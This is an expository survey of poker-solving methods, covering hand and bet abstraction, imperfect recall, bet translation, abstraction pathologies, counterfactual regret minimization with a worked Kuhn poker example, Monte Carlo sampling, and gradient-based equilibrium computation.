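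Their solution was to describe each hand by a histogram of the kinds of hand it could become in the next round. To make the preflop buckets, they started at the end of the game and sorted all 2.8 billion river hands into 5 clusters by probability of winning. They then gave each turn hand a histogram of its chances of landing in each river cluster, and sorted the turn hands into 10 clusters by these histograms using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups of near neighbors. In the same way, they sorted flop hands into 20 clusters by their histograms over the turn clusters, and the 1,326 starting hands into 20 buckets by their histograms over the flop clusters. For the later rounds, they repeated the procedure inside each bucket of the previous round, so a bucket holding only pairs of aces would be divided according to how those hands could develop. The finished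 abstraction had 20, 800, 4,800 and 28,800 buckets in the four rounds. The resulting program, GS3, beat every earlier program they tested, including Hyperborean.

One weakness was that they compared histograms by Euclidean distance. If three hands are certain to end in the weakest, the second-weakest and the strongest of ten clusters, Euclidean distance puts every pair of them equally far apart, at √2. Earth mover's distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one histogram into the other. If neighboring clusters are one step apart, the first two hands are at distance 1 and the first and third at distance 9, which is much closer to how a poker player would see them. In 2014 Ganzfried and Sandholm combined this measure with histograms over the next round's clusters, and Kim and Sandholm still describe the combination as the state of the art. Libratus, the Carnegie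 Mellon program that beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2017, used it.

Better clustering makes it more plausible that merged hands should be played the same way, but it does not guarantee, as lossless merging does, that an equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the real one. A strategy that is an exact equilibrium of the small game may still lose heavily in the real game. Nested buckets do preserve perfect recall, so a solver can still provably reach an equilibrium of the small game.

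### Forgetting on purpose

Remembering earlier rounds leaves fewer buckets for describing the current hand. In the ten-bucket abstraction, a player on the river can have any of 10,000 bucket sequences, but three of the four buckets in each sequence describe how good the hand was earlier. Only the last bucket, with ten possible values, separates hands by what happened on the river. If players could forget the earlier buckets, the abstraction could use 10,000 river buckets to describe the current hand.

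Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, tried this and found that strategies with imperfect recall beat comparable ones with perfect recall. Their programs won the limit runoff and the no-limit event at the 2008 competition. The drawback is theoretical, and they illustrate it with a small game. Player one chooses left or right and tells player two, who may abstain and lose 1. If player two plays on, they forget what they heard and must name the direction, winning 2 if right and losing 10 if wrong.

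Player two has two sensible plans: play on only after hearing "right" and then answer "right", or do the same with "left". An opponent who knows the plan picks the other direction, so player two loses 1. Against an opponent who picks at random, either plan earns (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 on average. Player two can guarantee only −1, but player one cannot keep player two's expected payoff below 1/2. These two values would be equal in an equilibrium, so this game has no equilibrium in behavior strategies.

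The same game shows what happens to CFR, which relies on averaging strategies. If player one goes left, the two plans earn −1 and 2, an average of 1/2. But if player two averages the probabilities at each decision, they play on half the time and then guess at random. That earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10\right) = -2.5.$$

CFR can still run on a large class of games with imperfect recall, but the proof that it converges no longer applies. Linear programming and the early gradient methods rely on the sequence form, whose vector of realization weights is not well defined without perfect recall, so they could not be applied to abstractions in which players forget earlier information.

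In *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*, Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm ran CFR on many computers for a champion no-limit program. This limited how they could design the abstraction, because the pieces on different machines could not overlap.

Most later programs discarded all information about earlier rounds, and in 2026 Fu and colleagues calculated how much detail this can lose. No more cards come after the river, so an abstraction based only on future outcomes can distinguish river hands only by how often they win, tie or lose against the 990 holdings the opponent could have. Only 20,687 different results are possible, so such an abstraction can divide the 2.4 billion strategically distinct river hands into at most 20,687 classes, however much memory is available. Adding the classes a hand belonged to in earlier rounds raises the limit to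 about 639 million.

Fu and colleagues compared abstractions with and without history in an invented three-round game small enough to solve without abstraction. Ignoring history left 3,957 classes of hands in the last round, including it gave 51,228, and lossless merging gave 62,020. Strategies computed with history were almost as hard to exploit as those from lossless merging, while those computed without it were clearly easier to exploit. The result is strong evidence that ignoring history discards useful information, but the method is not yet practical for hold'em, where 639 million river classes are far too many for most solvers. They leave an algorithm for compressing these classes to future work.

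### Leaving out bets

Limit hold'em programs could keep every betting option because a player has at most three at a time. In the 2007 no-limit game, the small blind alone had 999 possible first actions. *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player* (Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen, 2008) describes how their program Tartanian reduced these to a few. The first player to act in a round could check, bet half the pot, bet the whole pot, or go all-in. The next player could fold, call, raise by the pot, or go all-in. Tartanian's simplified game allowed three bets per round and left out any bet other than all-in that would commit more than half of a player's stack, since a player who has put in that much will rarely fold.

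Designers initially used their poker experience to choose which bet sizes to keep in the smaller game. Later work automated this choice, and a program using one of the algorithms in Hawkin's doctoral dissertation won a division of the 2012 competition.

Opponents can bet amounts that the smaller game leaves out, so the program also needs a rule for interpreting those bets. In 2007, Tartanian treated each one as the nearest allowed bet, measured in chips. Its smallest and largest raises at the start of a hand could be far apart. The small blind put in 5 chips for a pot-sized raise and 999 for an all-in raise. Tartanian would therefore treat a 500-chip raise as a 5-chip raise and call it with hands that were much too weak. Something similar happened at the competition, where a weak program called PokeMinn often put in 144 chips before the flop and Tartanian treated this as a pot-sized bet.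 Tartanian lost 42 chips (21 big blinds) per hand to PokeMinn, 28 times what it would have lost by folding every hand. It still finished second overall because the runoff eliminated PokeMinn early.

Gilpin and colleagues considered choosing at random between the two neighboring bets, with probabilities that depend on the distance in chips. The program would still treat the 500-chip raise as pot-sized about half the time. They preferred to compare ratios. The raise is 100 times the pot-sized bet of 5, but the all-in bet of 999 is only about twice the raise, so the program should treat the raise as all-in. This fixes the extreme cases, but an opponent can still exploit a fixed cutoff by choosing bets just on the profitable side of it.

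Ganzfried and Sandholm's pseudo-harmonic rule of 2013 avoids the cutoff. It starts from a simple situation in which the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or nothing. Let the pot be 1 and the bet $x$. A bluff wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses $x$ if the opponent calls, so it breaks even when the opponent calls with probability $1/(1+x)$. Now suppose the abstraction contains only a smaller bet $A$ and a larger bet $B$. The program reads $x$ as $A$ with probability $p$ and as $B$ otherwise. To call as often as it should, it needs

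$$\frac{p}{1+A} + \frac{1-p}{1+B} = \frac{1}{1+x},$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}.$$

With half-pot and pot-sized bets in the abstraction, $A = 1/2$ and $B = 1$. For a bet of three quarters of the pot, $x = 3/4$, and

$$p = \frac{(1/4)(3/2)}{(1/2)(7/4)} = \frac{3}{7}.$$

The program treats the bet as half the pot with probability 3/7 and as the whole pot with probability 4/7. It calls two thirds of half-pot bets and half of pot-sized bets, so it calls this bet with probability 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, which is the correct frequency.

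By contrast, the ratio rule always treats this bet as pot-sized, because 1 ÷ 3/4 is smaller than 3/4 ÷ 1/2. The program then calls only half the time, so each bluff earns the opponent, on average, 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/8 of the pot. The pseudo-harmonic rule treats the 500-chip raise as pot-sized less than 1% of the time.

The derivation covers one very simple situation, so in real hold'em the rule is a sensible heuristic without a guarantee. The rule also leaves the program using the wrong pot size. After a three-quarter-pot bet and a call, the real pot is 2.5 times its old size, but the program's strategy assumes 2 or 3. Brown and Sandholm later avoided translation by computing a new response to the actual bet during play.

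### When a finer abstraction is worse

Refining an abstraction can make the resulting strategy weaker, although teams generally assumed it would make it stronger. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed this in Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Some finer abstractions gave more exploitable strategies than coarser ones, for both card and betting abstractions.

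In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, refining the abstraction can double the exploitability of its solution. Suppose a win with scissors is worth two units and any other win is worth one. The game is still symmetric, so its value is zero. In the coarsest abstraction, both players have only rock, so the solution is to play rock, which loses one unit to paper in the real game. If a finer abstraction gives both players paper as well, the solution is always to play paper, because paper beats rock. In the real game, that loses two units to scissors.

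The solver was correct in both cases. Adding paper gave the player a new option without giving the opponent the reply that beats it. In poker, an extra bet size may similarly look profitable only because the opponent's buckets in the small game are too coarse for a proper response.

The problem goes away if the opponent keeps every option. If player one has only rock and player two has all three moves, player one loses 1 as before. If player one has rock and paper, the solution is to play each half the time, and the worst loss falls to 1/2. Fu and colleagues restate the general theorem, proved by Waugh's team for games with perfect recall, that refining a player's abstraction cannot make that player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable if the opponent is unabstracted. The solver then finds the strategy with the best worst case in the full game among those the abstraction allows, and refinement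 only adds strategies to choose from. An unabstracted opponent did not fit in memory, but a later variant of CFR called CFR-BR found a way around this for limit hold'em.

Pathologies are consistent with the 2007 match results, because a program can win more against other programs without losing less to a best response. Pathologies also meant that a team could not infer lower exploitability from better match results, and no one could measure exploitability in full limit hold'em until 2011.

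When the small game is close enough to the real one, the error from solving it instead has a provable bound. In the simplest case, the two games have matching trees and the payoffs at corresponding leaves differ by at most δ. Changing strategy can then gain at most 2δ more in one game than in the other, so an equilibrium of the small game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the real one. Between 2014 and 2018, Kroer and Sandholm proved more general bounds that also cover errors in the chance probabilities and some forms of forgetting. These bounds are of little use for the abstractions used in hold'em, because two hands in the same bucket can have opposite results against the same opposing hand, which makes δ as large as the pot. Kim and Sandholm add that the general-purpose abstraction methods based on this theory do not scale well.

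### Abstraction without poker knowledge

Abstraction is still used. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) lists it alongside sampling, pruning and learned approximation as a way to run CFR on games too large to traverse in full. Hand strength applies only to poker, however, so anyone who wants to shrink a different game has to find another measure of similarity.

Kim and Sandholm borrowed a method from language processing. Word embeddings turn each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. They treated each move or deal as a word and each record of play as a sentence, then clustered the embeddings with k-means. On Kuhn poker with 256 cards, they trained the embeddings on a billion hands of equilibrium play. They did not give the method the ranking of the cards, yet the nearest neighbors of card 127 were all between 119 and 126.

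The resulting abstractions were generally less exploitable than those made by random merging, but bucketing by card strength did better still. The experiment is also circular, because its training data came from an equilibrium, which the abstraction is supposed to help find. Kim and Sandholm suggest using records of human play instead. They also tried ready-made embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which need no game records, on a 26-card version of Leduc hold'em. These also did better than random merging but almost always did worse than bucketing by strength.

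## How does counterfactual regret minimization work?

Even the abstract games were too large for linear programming. The ten-bucket version of limit hold'em has 57.3 million information sets, and Zinkevich and colleagues solved it in 2007 with CFR, in which two simulated players play the game against each other many times. After each repetition, both shift toward the actions that would have earned more. Their strategies may keep changing forever, but their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

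### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players repeat a game $T$ times, using strategies $\sigma_1^t$ and $\sigma_2^t$ in repetition $t$. Player one's average regret is how much more per repetition the best single strategy would have earned against the same opposing strategies:

$$R_1^T = \frac{1}{T}\max_{\sigma_1'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2^t)-u_1(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2^t)\right].$$

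Regret is measured against the best single fixed strategy, not against the best reply to each repetition. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played each move equally often, any fixed move would have broken even. A player who broke even therefore has no regret, although someone who knew each move in advance would have won every time.

If both players' average regrets are at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. To prove this, let $\bar\sigma_2$ be a strategy that plays exactly like someone who picks one of player two's $T$ strategies at random before the deal and then follows it. The payoff of any $\sigma_1'$ against $\bar\sigma_2$ is then the average of its payoffs against the $T$ strategies. Define $\bar\sigma_1$ in the same way, and let $\bar u$ be player one's average payoff over the $T$ repetitions. Player one's low regret means that

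$$\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1',\bar\sigma_2) \le \bar u + \varepsilon.$$

Player two's average payoff is $-\bar u$, so player two's low regret means that

$$\min_{\sigma_2'} u_1(\bar\sigma_1,\sigma_2') \ge \bar u - \varepsilon.$$

The maximum and the minimum are therefore at most 2ε apart. The payoff when both players use their average strategies lies between them, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. Exploitability is half of the gap, so it is at most ε.

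The proof works however the players chose their strategies, so any rule that drives regret to zero will find an equilibrium. It requires the game to be zero-sum, because otherwise player two's average payoff would not be $-\bar u$.

### Regret matching

CFR uses regret matching, a rule Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. A player adds up the regret for each action over all past repetitions, then plays each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

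Neller and Lanctot give an example in rock-paper-scissors. A player throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have earned 1 more and scissors 2 more, so the player next throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then throws scissors and loses to rock, the total for rock rises by 1 and the total for paper by 2. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

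Regret matching keeps regret low against any opponent, by an argument that goes back to a theorem of David Blackwell from 1956. Consider a single decision with a set of actions $A$, whose payoffs in any one repetition differ by at most $\Delta$. Let $R(a)$ be the total regret for action $a$ so far, $R^+(a)$ the same number with negative values replaced by zero, and $p(a)$ the probability of playing $a$. The next repetition adds a regret of

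$$r(a) = u(a) - \sum_b p(b)\,u(b).$$

The average of these new regrets, using the probabilities $p$, is zero, because a mixture of actions earns exactly its own average. Since $p(a)$ is proportional to $R^+(a)$, it follows that $\sum_a R^+(a)\,r(a) = 0$. Now square the positive part of each new total:

$$\left((R(a)+r(a))^+\right)^2 \le R^+(a)^2 + 2R^+(a)\,r(a) + r(a)^2.$$

When we add this up over the actions, the middle terms cancel. The sum of squares therefore grows by at most $|A|\Delta^2$ per repetition and is at most $T|A|\Delta^2$ after $T$ repetitions. No total can exceed the square root of that, and dividing by $T$ gives the average regret:

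$$R^T \le \frac{\Delta\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Each new list of regrets, treated as a vector, is at right angles to the vector of positive totals so far, so the length of the totals vector grows like $\sqrt T$ instead of $T$. Halving the bound takes four times as many repetitions. In rock-paper-scissors, where $\Delta = 2$ and $|A| = 3$, reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 120,000 repetitions.

One could apply regret matching to poker directly by treating every complete plan as an action. As Gibson points out, this would require storing a number for every plan, and even small games like Leduc hold'em have far too many plans. Geoffrey Gordon had already found a way to minimize regret with the much more compact realization weights of the sequence form, but his method had to solve a computationally demanding quadratic program in every iteration.

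### Splitting regret among information sets

Zinkevich and colleagues instead run a separate copy of regret matching at each information set. To do this, they needed a measure of an action's value at a single information set such that low regret at every information set implies low regret for the whole strategy.

Their measure is the counterfactual value. For a node $h$, let $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)$ be the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions allow the game to reach $h$, leaving out player $i$'s own action probabilities. Let $u_i(\sigma,h)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff from $h$ onward. The counterfactual value of an information set $I$ is

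$$v_i(\sigma,I) = \sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\,u_i(\sigma,h).$$

The name comes from the question it answers, which is what player $i$ could expect at $I$ if they had tried to get there. Write $v_i(\sigma,I,a)$ for the value when player $i$ always takes action $a$ at $I$ and otherwise plays as before. In iteration $t$, the counterfactual regret for $a$ is the amount by which this exceeds the value of the strategy that the player actually used:

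$$v_i(\sigma^t,I,a) - v_i(\sigma^t,I).$$

Let $R^T(I,a)$ be the average of these regrets over $T$ iterations. The central theorem is that

$$R_i^T \le \sum_{I}\max_a R^{T,+}(I,a),$$

where the sum runs over all of player $i$'s information sets and the plus sign again replaces negative values with zero. A player's total regret is at most the sum of the largest positive regrets at each information set.

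This can be shown by working up from the bottom of the tree. At a player's last decision, the most they could have gained in hindsight is the largest regret of any action at that information set. One decision earlier, they could have gained by choosing a different action and by playing better afterwards. The most they could have gained from changing only that action is again the largest regret at that information set. The gain from playing better afterwards is at most the sum of the possible gains at the information sets that follow, which the previous step bounded. These gains can be added because the counterfactual weight of each later information set already includes the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead there. With perfect recall, no information set can follow two different actions, so each is counted only once.

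The weights must exclude the player's own probabilities because a better strategy might reach situations that the player's actual strategy never reaches. For example, a player who always bets with the 3 in Kuhn poker never faces a bet after checking with it. If regret in that situation had zero weight, the player would never learn to call, and checking might continue to look bad only because of the mistakes that followed it.

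With regret matching at every information set, the two results together give

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s information sets, $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them, and $\Delta$ is now the range of payoffs in the whole game. The later variant CFR+ changes how the regrets add up and is usually much faster in practice.

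### One iteration of Kuhn poker

An iteration of CFR has four steps:

1. At every information set, turn the regret totals into action probabilities by regret matching.
2. Go through the whole game tree and compute the counterfactual value of each action.
3. Add the new regrets to the totals.
4. Add the strategies just used to a running average.

All the totals start at zero, so both players choose each action half the time. Suppose player one holds the 3. The opponent holds the 1 or the 2, and each of these deals has probability 1/6.

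If player one bets, the opponent folds half the time and calls the other half, so player one wins 1 or 2. Betting earns 1.5 on average against either card, so its counterfactual value is 2 × 1/6 × 1.5 = 0.5. If player one checks, the opponent also checks half the time, and player one wins 1. The other half of the time, the opponent bets, and player one either calls and wins 2 or folds and loses 1, for an average of 0.5. Checking earns 0.75 on average, so its counterfactual value is 2 × 1/6 × 0.75 = 0.25.

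The current strategy bets and checks with equal probability and has a value of 0.375. The regrets are +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for checking, so in the next iteration player one always bets with the 3. The same calculation for the other cards gives the following results.

| Player one's card | Value of betting | Value of checking | Regret for betting | Bets in iteration 2 | Bets in iteration 3 |
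|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1/8 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 1/6 | −1/12 | +1/8 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | −1/6 | −5/12 | +1/8 | 100% | 37.5% |

After one iteration, player one bets with every card, because betting works well against an opponent who folds half the time regardless of their card. But player two now calls a bet with the 2 or the 3 and folds the 1, which is the best response to someone who always bets. As a result, player one loses an average of 1/3 per hand in the second iteration, six times as much as with perfect play.

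When player one holds the 3, betting now wins 1 if player two holds the 1 and 2 if player two holds the 2, for a counterfactual value of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. Checking would have been worth more, 4/6 = 2/3, because player two now bets with any card after a check, and player one would call and win 2. The new regret for checking is 1/6, which raises its total from −1/8 to 1/24, while the total for betting stays at 1/8. In the third iteration player one therefore bets with the 3 three quarters of the time rather than always.

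The central theorem's bound can overestimate regret, as it does here in the first iteration. The best reply to random play would have earned player one 3/8 more than the uniform strategy did, but the positive regrets at player one's six information sets add up to 19/24, about twice as much. For instance, the sum includes the gain from calling with the 3 after a check, even though a player who bets with the 3 never gets to make that call.

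### Averaging the strategies correctly

In CFR, the average strategy converges to an equilibrium, not the final one. Neller and Lanctot write that people misunderstand this point about CFR most often. In the Kuhn example, the strategy for the second iteration was easy to exploit, and the strategies in later iterations can also swing back and forth.

The equilibrium proof needs an average strategy that is equivalent to picking one of the $T$ strategies at random and playing it for the whole game. Taking a simple average of the probabilities at each information set doesn't produce this. Suppose player one holds the 2 and two iterations have run. In the first strategy, player one checks half the time and calls half of the bets that follow. In the second, player one always bets, but would call every time if they had checked. The simple average of the two calling probabilities is 3/4. But a player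 who picks one of the two strategies at random checks only when using the first, so they call half of the bets they face.

CFR therefore weights each iteration by $\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)$, the probability that player $i$'s own actions lead to the information set:

$$\bar\sigma_i^T(I,a) = \frac{\sum_t \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I,a)}{\sum_t \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

In the example, the weights are 1/2 and 0, which gives the correct answer of 1/2. Weighting the average this way is the same as averaging the realization weights of the sequence form and converting the result back into action probabilities.

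A program needs to store only two numbers for each action at each information set, the regret total and the numerator of this average. That is 48 numbers for Kuhn poker and fewer than 350 million for the ten-bucket abstraction, which has at most three actions at each information set.

### The 2007 experiment

A full iteration of the ten-bucket game would still have to visit 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> states. Zinkevich and colleagues instead chose one random deal per iteration, meaning a sequence of buckets for each player, and updated only the information sets possible with that deal. Each iteration then visited 18,496 states and 6,378 information sets. One processor core completed about 750 iterations per second, and four processors completed about 1,700.

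The program ran 2 billion iterations in just under 14 days on four processors. A best response inside the abstraction could win only 2.2 mbb/g from the resulting strategy. After 200 million iterations, which took less than two days, that figure was already below 13 mbb/g, although the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average.

| Buckets per round | Iterations (millions) | Hours | Exploitability inside the abstraction (mbb/g) |
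|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 33 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 200 | 75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 750 | 261 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 326 (four processors) | 2.2 |

The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets, while the time per iteration hardly changed. The largest games that the best competing methods had solved were about the size of the five-bucket game and had taken many days. CFR needed 33 hours on one processor for the five-bucket game. The ten-bucket game was about 250 times larger.

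The measured exploitability of 2.2 mbb/g is far lower than the theory guarantees. Zinkevich and colleagues proved a tighter bound for poker that doesn't depend on the number of card buckets, because the probabilities of the different deals always add up to one. But this bound still multiplies the range of payoffs, 48 small bets, by the number of betting situations. After 2 billion iterations, even without the extra error from sampling, it would allow an exploitability of more than 4,800 mbb/g, over six times what a player loses by folding every hand. The measurement is therefore much better evidence for the method than the theorem, which guarantees only that the error will eventually disappear.

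The strategies also did well in the full game. The ten-bucket strategy beat PsOpti4, the stronger half of the program that won the 2006 competition, by 55 mbb/g, and beat S2298, a newer equilibrium program from the same group, by 36 mbb/g. Zinkevich and colleagues then played their eight-bucket strategy against the four programs from the 2006 bankroll tournament and compared its winnings with those of S2298.

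| Opponent | Eight-bucket CFR strategy (mbb/g) | S2298 (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 106 | 61 |
| BluffBot | 170 | 113 |
| Monash BPP | 746 | 695 |
| Teddy | 517 | 474 |
| Average | 385 | 336 |

The CFR strategy won about 50 mbb/g more than S2298 from each opponent, weak or strong. It had more buckets and allowed four bets per round instead of three, so the difference reflects the benefit of solving a larger game more than any advantage of CFR on a game of the same size.

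### Sampling the game tree

Choosing a random deal helps in poker because most of the tree's size comes from the cards. It helps less in games where the players' choices make the tree large. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009) described Monte Carlo CFR, a family of algorithms that can also sample the players' actions.

In each iteration, the program randomly selects a set $Q$ of leaves and ignores the rest of the tree. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that the selection includes leaf $z$. To make up for the iterations that leave it out, the program divides the leaf's contribution by $q(z)$. The estimated counterfactual value is

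$$\tilde v_i(\sigma,I) = \sum_{z\in Q\cap Z_I}\frac{1}{q(z)}\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h_z)\,\pi^\sigma(h_z,z)\,u_i(z),$$

where $Z_I$ is the set of leaves below $I$, $h_z$ is the node of $I$ on the way to $z$, and $\pi^\sigma(h_z,z)$ is the probability of getting from that node to the leaf. A leaf enters the sum with probability $q(z)$ and then counts $1/q(z)$ times, so on average it contributes exactly what it does in a full iteration. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. It requires every leaf that matters to have some chance of selection.

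Lanctot and colleagues introduced two ways to choose the leaves. In outcome sampling, the program plays out a single hand and updates only the information sets along the way. In external sampling, it updates one player at a time, trying all of that player's actions but picking the cards and the opponent's actions at random. In this case, $q(z)$ equals the probability that the cards and the opponent contribute to reaching the leaf. The two cancel, so the program can use the payoffs it finds without dividing by small numbers.

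Sampling makes the estimates noisy. In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, the true counterfactual value of betting with the 3 is 0.5. Under outcome sampling with uniform play, the hand in which player one bets with the 3 and an opponent holding a particular card calls has probability 1/24. When this hand comes up, the estimate is (1/6 × 1/2 × 2)/(1/24) = 4. If the opponent folds instead, the estimate is 2, and in every other hand it is 0.

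| Method | Leaves visited per iteration | Possible estimates of the value 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traversal | 30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sampling only the deal | 5 | 1.5 or 0 | 0.71 |
| External sampling | 2 or 3 per player | 2, 1 or 0 | 0.76 |
| Outcome sampling | 1 | 4, 2 or 0 | 1.19 |

External sampling visits about half as many leaves per player as sampling only the deal, with hardly any more noise. Lanctot and colleagues proved that its regret falls at the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate as ordinary CFR's, though the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 7.3 times as large. But if the players make about the same number of decisions, an iteration takes time proportional only to the square root of the tree's size. For outcome sampling, the bound is larger by a further factor of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability of selecting any leaf. That factor is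 already 48 in Kuhn poker with uniform sampling.

They compared the methods on four games of similar size. One was a seven-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid for prizes with the cards in their hands. An iteration took 110 seconds with ordinary CFR, 150 milliseconds with external sampling and 150 microseconds with outcome sampling. Both sampling methods reached an exploitability of 0.25 after visiting a few million nodes, whereas ordinary CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling also did better than ordinary CFR in the other three games, though only slightly in a form of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, where outcome sampling did worse than ordinary CFR.

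In this comparison, ordinary CFR ran faster because it skipped any part of the tree that the opponent's current strategy never reaches, where all the counterfactual regrets are zero. In the tic-tac-toe game, this cut an iteration from 142 million nodes at the start to as few as 5 million later on.

Outcome sampling had to explore to work, so it chose a random action 60% of the time and otherwise followed the current strategy. This rate worked well in all four games, although the bound is tightest when actions are chosen as evenly as possible. Concentrating on likely hands evidently made up for the greater risk of very noisy estimates for unlikely ones.

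Sampling also complicates the average strategy, because an information set gets no update in the iterations that miss it. An appendix to the technical report version of *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* describes a shortcut that counts the current strategy once for every iteration since the last visit. This performed well, although the result is not a true average. A program can get an unbiased average by dividing each update by the probability of the visit, but this adds more noise.

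Both methods remained in use. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, the poker programs that later beat top professionals used Monte Carlo CFR to compute strategies before play. Outcome sampling also lets a program learn from hands as they are played, without a simulator that can return to earlier positions and try other actions. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) uses it for this reason to train neural networks.

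### Dealing the cards more evenly

Random deals are uneven in the short run. Kuhn poker has six possible deals, and seven independent draws include all six only about 5% of the time. In *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) reduced this unevenness by making each draw depend on the previous ones.

Their program keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each chance node. The number starts at a random value. After each visit, the program adds 0.618..., the golden ratio minus one, and subtracts 1 if the sum passes 1. To pick an outcome, it divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and chooses the outcome whose piece contains the number. With six equally likely deals and a starting value of 0, the first seven draws are deals 1, 4, 2, 6, 3, 1 and 5, which include all six.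 After $N$ visits, the error in each outcome's frequency is at most proportional to $\log N/N$, whereas with independent draws it is typically around $1/\sqrt N$.

Li and colleagues tested this with external sampling, using 200 pairs of runs per game. With the same number of node visits, exploitability was 27.6% lower in Kuhn poker and 24.6% lower in Leduc hold'em. If the error falls like $1/\sqrt T$, achieving the same reductions without the new draws would take between 75% and 90% more iterations. The new draws took no measurable extra time. In a four-card version of Goofspiel the reduction was only 4.3%, and in the bluffing game Liar's Dice they detected none.

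They also found no detectable gain in four endgames from no-limit hold'em, probably because the program rarely returned to the same chance node. The median number of visits was between 3 and 10, compared with tens or hundreds in the small poker games. The method has therefore helped mainly in games small enough to solve without sampling, and it isn't clear that it would help in full-size poker.

The theory is also incomplete. Each draw on its own has the correct distribution, and the regret estimates are unbiased if the sequence of strategies is fixed in advance. But in an actual run, earlier draws affect the strategies, which affect how often the program returns to a chance node, so the estimates can become biased. Li and colleagues proved the usual $1/\sqrt T$ guarantee only for a version that restarts its sequences in every traversal. When they tested a similar version that restarted in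 every iteration, it performed barely better than independent draws.

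## How do gradient methods solve the same problem?

While Alberta was developing CFR, Carnegie Mellon's group went back to the sequence form and treated the whole game as one optimization problem,

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y.$$

Player one chooses the realization weights $x$ to maximize the payoff, and player two chooses $y$ to minimize it. A solution is a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Linear programming finds one exactly but needs too much memory. A first-order method uses only gradients, which here are the products $Ay$ and $A^\top x$. Each entry of $Ay$ corresponds to one of player one's sequences. It is the sum of the payoffs at the leaves where player one's moves form that sequence, each weighted by the probability that chance and player two make the moves leading there. Computing these products takes one pass over the leaves, and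 the program needs to store only a few vectors the same length as $x$ or $y$.

### A worst case with corners

Player one wants to maximize the worst-case payoff, $f(x) = \min_y x^\top A y$. For any $x$, one of player two's deterministic plans achieves this minimum. So $f$ is the minimum of finitely many linear functions, one per plan, and its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at corners.

Kuhn poker shows what this looks like. Suppose player one uses the $\gamma = 0$ strategy but calls a bet with the 2 with probability $c$, and player two bluffs with the 1 with probability $b$. Adding up the six deals gives player one an average payoff of

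$$\frac{-c + b(3c-1)}{6}.$$

Player two's best reply switches from always bluffing to never bluffing at $c = 1/3$, so player one's payoff is $(2c-1)/6$ below that point and $-c/6$ above it. The graph is two straight lines that meet in a peak at $c = 1/3$, where the payoff is the game's value of −1/18.

The simplest gradient method computes the slope, takes a step uphill in proportion to it, and repeats. On this tent the slope is 1/3 on the left and −1/6 on the right, however close $c$ is to the peak, so the steps don't shrink as the method nears the peak. With a step of 0.3 times the slope, starting from $c = 0$, the method climbs to 0.3 and then cycles through 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3 forever. The usual remedy is to scale the $t$-th step by $1/\sqrt t$. The error then falls only like $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as in CFR's guarantee.

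A second difficulty in a full game is that a step along the gradient usually produces a vector that is not a valid strategy, because some weights are negative or don't add up to the weight of the sequence before them. The program has to replace it with the nearest valid strategy, which in general means solving a quadratic program over all the sequences at once.

### Smoothing the best response

The corners exist because player two's best response jumps. At $c = 0.33$ player two always bluffs and at $c = 0.34$ never does. In 2005 the optimization theorist Yurii Nesterov showed how to remove such corners by charging player two for extreme choices:

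$$f_\mu(x) = \min_y \left[x^\top A y + \mu\, d(y)\right].$$

The function $d$ must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some minimum amount $\varphi$ in every direction. This makes the minimizing $y$ unique and ensures that it changes gradually as $x$ changes. The number $\mu$ controls the amount of smoothing.

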